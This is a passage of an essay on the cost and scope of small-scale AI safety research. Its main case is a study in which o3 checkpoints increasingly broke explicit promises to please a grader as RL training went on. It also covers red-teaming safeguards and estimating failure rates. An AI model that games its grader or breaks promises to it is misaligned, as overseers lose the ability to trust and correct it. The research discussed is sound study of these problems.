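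A model with a high average score can still be weak at the skill under study. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. A researcher who measured cyberattack risk on Kimi would probably underestimate the risk from closed models with similar overall scores.

### Questions that need a company's own checkpoints

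*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies whether reinforcement learning teaches models to please the grader when the grader's preferences differ from the developer's. Observing ordinary behavior can't answer this, because whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, a model trying to please the grader acts the same as one trying to do what the developer intended.

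The researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They first had a language model write thousands of news articles, memos and other documents set in a world where, for example, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In a second set of documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. They trained one copy of the model on each set, then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. If the copies behave differently, the difference shows whether the model follows the grader or OpenAI's leadership.

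The documents have to describe what both sides want. An earlier version described only one side's wishes, and the models guessed that everyone else wanted the same thing. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

They applied the method to versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

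| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column is the difference in ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the rate. Højmark and colleagues prefer this scale because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On average across 14 coding tests, the effect also grew during training, although the strength of the trend varied.

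An outside group could reproduce almost all of this, but not the table. OpenAI has not released the early and late versions of o3, so a larger budget would not help. Apollo Research had access to them because it worked with OpenAI. Other evidence on the subject also relies on data that only the developer has. Højmark and colleagues cite a report in which Anthropic read the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and found signs that the model was thinking about grading, without mentioning it, in about 5% of the sampled episodes.

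The method is cheap. Højmark and colleagues also ran it on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, with rank-32 adapters. After training that rewarded cheating on tests, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. At Tinker's price of $0.74 per million tokens, training one copy on 20 million tokens costs about $15. Writing the documents costs more. One comparison needs about 40 million tokens, which would cost $400 at Kimi's output price and much less with a smaller model.

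Outsiders can also look for public substitutes for a company's checkpoints. They can run reinforcement learning on an open model and save versions along the way, which tests whether the effect can occur but not whether it occurred in o3. They could also compare Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, which Maier reports share a base and differ mainly in how much further training they received. If a hosted service offered both at Tinker's K3.1 Pro price, training two opposed copies of each would cost about $2,600. A difference between them would be hard to attribute to reinforcement learning specifically, because there are only two versions and many changes between them.

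### Questions that need very many trials

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, independently. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, a researcher needs enough clean trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the researcher needs about 474,000 trials in total to make the same claim.

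The cost depends on the length of a trial. This table uses the sampling speeds and prices given earlier and, for the agent, Ndzomga's median of $163 for 50 software tasks.

| One trial | Cost of running 300,000 |
|---|---|
| 200-token answer from an 8B model | $5 |
| 10,000 tokens of reasoning from an 8B model | at least $735 |
| 10,000 tokens of reasoning from Kimi K3.1 Pro | $30,000 |
| Software task done by an agent | $980,000 |

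Judging 300,000 short answers costs another $1,500, and a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 leaves someone about 300 false alarms to read. A judge that misses half of all failures doubles the number of trials needed. The trials also have to resemble the situation the claim is about. Sampling 3,000 answers to each of 100 prompts gives 300,000 answers but shows little about how the model responds to other prompts.

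Agents are expensive to study even when failures are common. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 3% rate takes about 765 tasks per condition, or $5,000 for two conditions at Ndzomga's median. Longer tasks cost far more because the agent rereads its transcript at every step. If the transcript grows steadily to 100,000 tokens over 200 steps, the agent reads about 10 million tokens, which costs $20 at Kimi's input price unless the provider discounts text it has already processed. At $20 per task, the same comparison would cost more than $30,000.

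Ordinary use gives companies many chances to observe a rare failure. A model that handles ten million requests a day and fails once in 100,000 fails a hundred times a day. A small group can instead look for prompts that make the failure more common. If it finds a type of prompt on which a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. One failure is enough to refute a claim that the safeguard always works, but it can't show how often the safeguard fails in ordinary use.

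### What small-scale work is worth

Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. Some think small-scale work yields mechanisms, methods and counterexamples that also apply to the largest models, while others think the decisive evidence is inside the companies that train those models.

*$100K or 100 Days* argues that universities are the ideal place for careful, controlled experiments. For example, researchers at first credited the image model CLIP's success to its training objective, but controlled experiments showed years later that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Groups with smaller budgets could have discovered this sooner if they had believed they could afford the experiments. Thinking Machines lists safety questions that need only open weights and fine-tuning. For instance, a researcher could teach a model planning, tool use and knowledge of a dangerous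 subject separately, then check whether it combines them into a behavior that no training example showed.

Results like the one on o3 are an argument for looking inside the companies. The gap was 16 points in the early version and 78 in the late one, so anyone who had only the early version would have reported the smaller gap and perhaps moved on. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that groups without industrial-scale compute can study smaller models but may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. Asking a company for access doesn't fully solve this, because the company then helps decide which of its claims outsiders can check.

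A small group could have done only part of the o3 study. Højmark and colleagues developed their method on open models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership, so they knew the right answer in advance. This let them discover that describing only one side's wishes didn't work. A small group could have done all of this work, and the final measurement would have been worthless without it. But the finding that matters most for policy, that pressure from reinforcement learning had changed a real company's model, required OpenAI's checkpoints.

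Small-scale work is therefore most reliable for showing that something can happen or that a method fails, and least reliable for estimating how common a problem is in a particular closed model. In the earlier comparison of small and large models, rates transferred worse than mechanisms.

A more radical objection is that experiments on any current model miss the main danger, because a far more capable system may behave in ways that weaker ones show no sign of. If so, the objection applies to the companies' experiments as much as to a small group's, and is a reason to spend the money on theory or policy instead.

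### Whether compute is the best use of safety money

Some donors ask whether $10,000 of GPU time can be worth as much as the same gift to an effective health charity. They point out that an organization thinks hard before adding a salary, while a single experiment can use a similar sum with little scrutiny. The usual reply is that people cost far more than compute. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used, $10,000 pays for 84 hours of a researcher's time, so if a project isn't worth $10,000 of compute, it probably isn't worth the researcher's month either. This is a fair answer for a typical project, but less convincing for the fellows who spent more than $40,000 on compute in three months. Asking for a written reason for each large run seems a small burden.

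Another objection is that the main bottleneck in safety research is a shortage of good ideas, not compute. An interpretability researcher argues this in *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, while noting that people waste much of their time launching runs and reading graphs. The researcher first estimated that better tools for AI agents could speed up the work by a factor of 3 to 5. Two months later, after the team had moved from toy models to real ones, the researcher lowered the estimate to 1.5 to 2. Runs that had taken less than an hour now took more than three hours, and the results were harder to interpret. By this account, extra compute is most valuable when it shortens the wait between an idea and its result, so a group may learn more from a second GPU than from a larger model.

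The size of the companies' own safety efforts also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company and assumes it gives 5% of its compute to safety, but notes that safety research is hard to tell from capability research. If a company with 100,000 GPUs gave 5%, its safety teams would use as many GPU-hours in three hours as $50,000 buys at the H100 price.

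In Gan's main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. These numbers depend on the risks Gan assumes and on the assumption that more compute produces more safety knowledge. People who think safety research is limited mainly by ideas dispute the second assumption.

A small group adds almost nothing to the total compute used for safety research. Its experiments are worth paying for when a company has no reason to run them, or when the results are more credible from someone who doesn't sell the model. An ordinary test of a popular safeguard on a popular model often meets neither condition, since the developer has probably run it on a larger scale.

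### A test for a proposed question

Before spending money, a researcher can write one sentence stating what the paper would claim if everything worked, then ask five questions about that claim.

1. Does the sentence name a closed model or a company's training run? If so, the researcher needs that company's help or a different sentence.
2. Does it depend on a model never having learned something? If so, the researcher should look for released models first, and then price a 1B pretraining run.
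3. Can the chosen model do the behavior when someone tells it to? If not, the researcher needs a stronger model.
4. How many trials would it take to support the opposite result? A study that can afford only one of the two answers should claim only that one.
5. Would a company run the same experiment anyway, and would people believe its answer?

A small group cannot test whether reinforcement learning makes frontier models deceive their developers, because that requires checkpoints that no outsider has. It can test whether rewarding GPT-OSS-120B for cheating on tests makes the model break promises when it believes the grader wants that. The model is public and can do the task, and the gap to detect is probably tens of percentage points. Training the beliefs into the two copies costs about $30, excluding documents and testing.

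The claim "this safeguard fails less than once in 100,000 agent tasks" passes the first three questions if the model is open, but the fourth question shows that testing it would cost about $1 million. A small group could instead spend $5,000 trying to break the safeguard. If the group succeeds, the developer can't easily dismiss the result. If about 1,500 varied attempts all fail, the group can report a failure rate below 0.2% for attacks of that kind.
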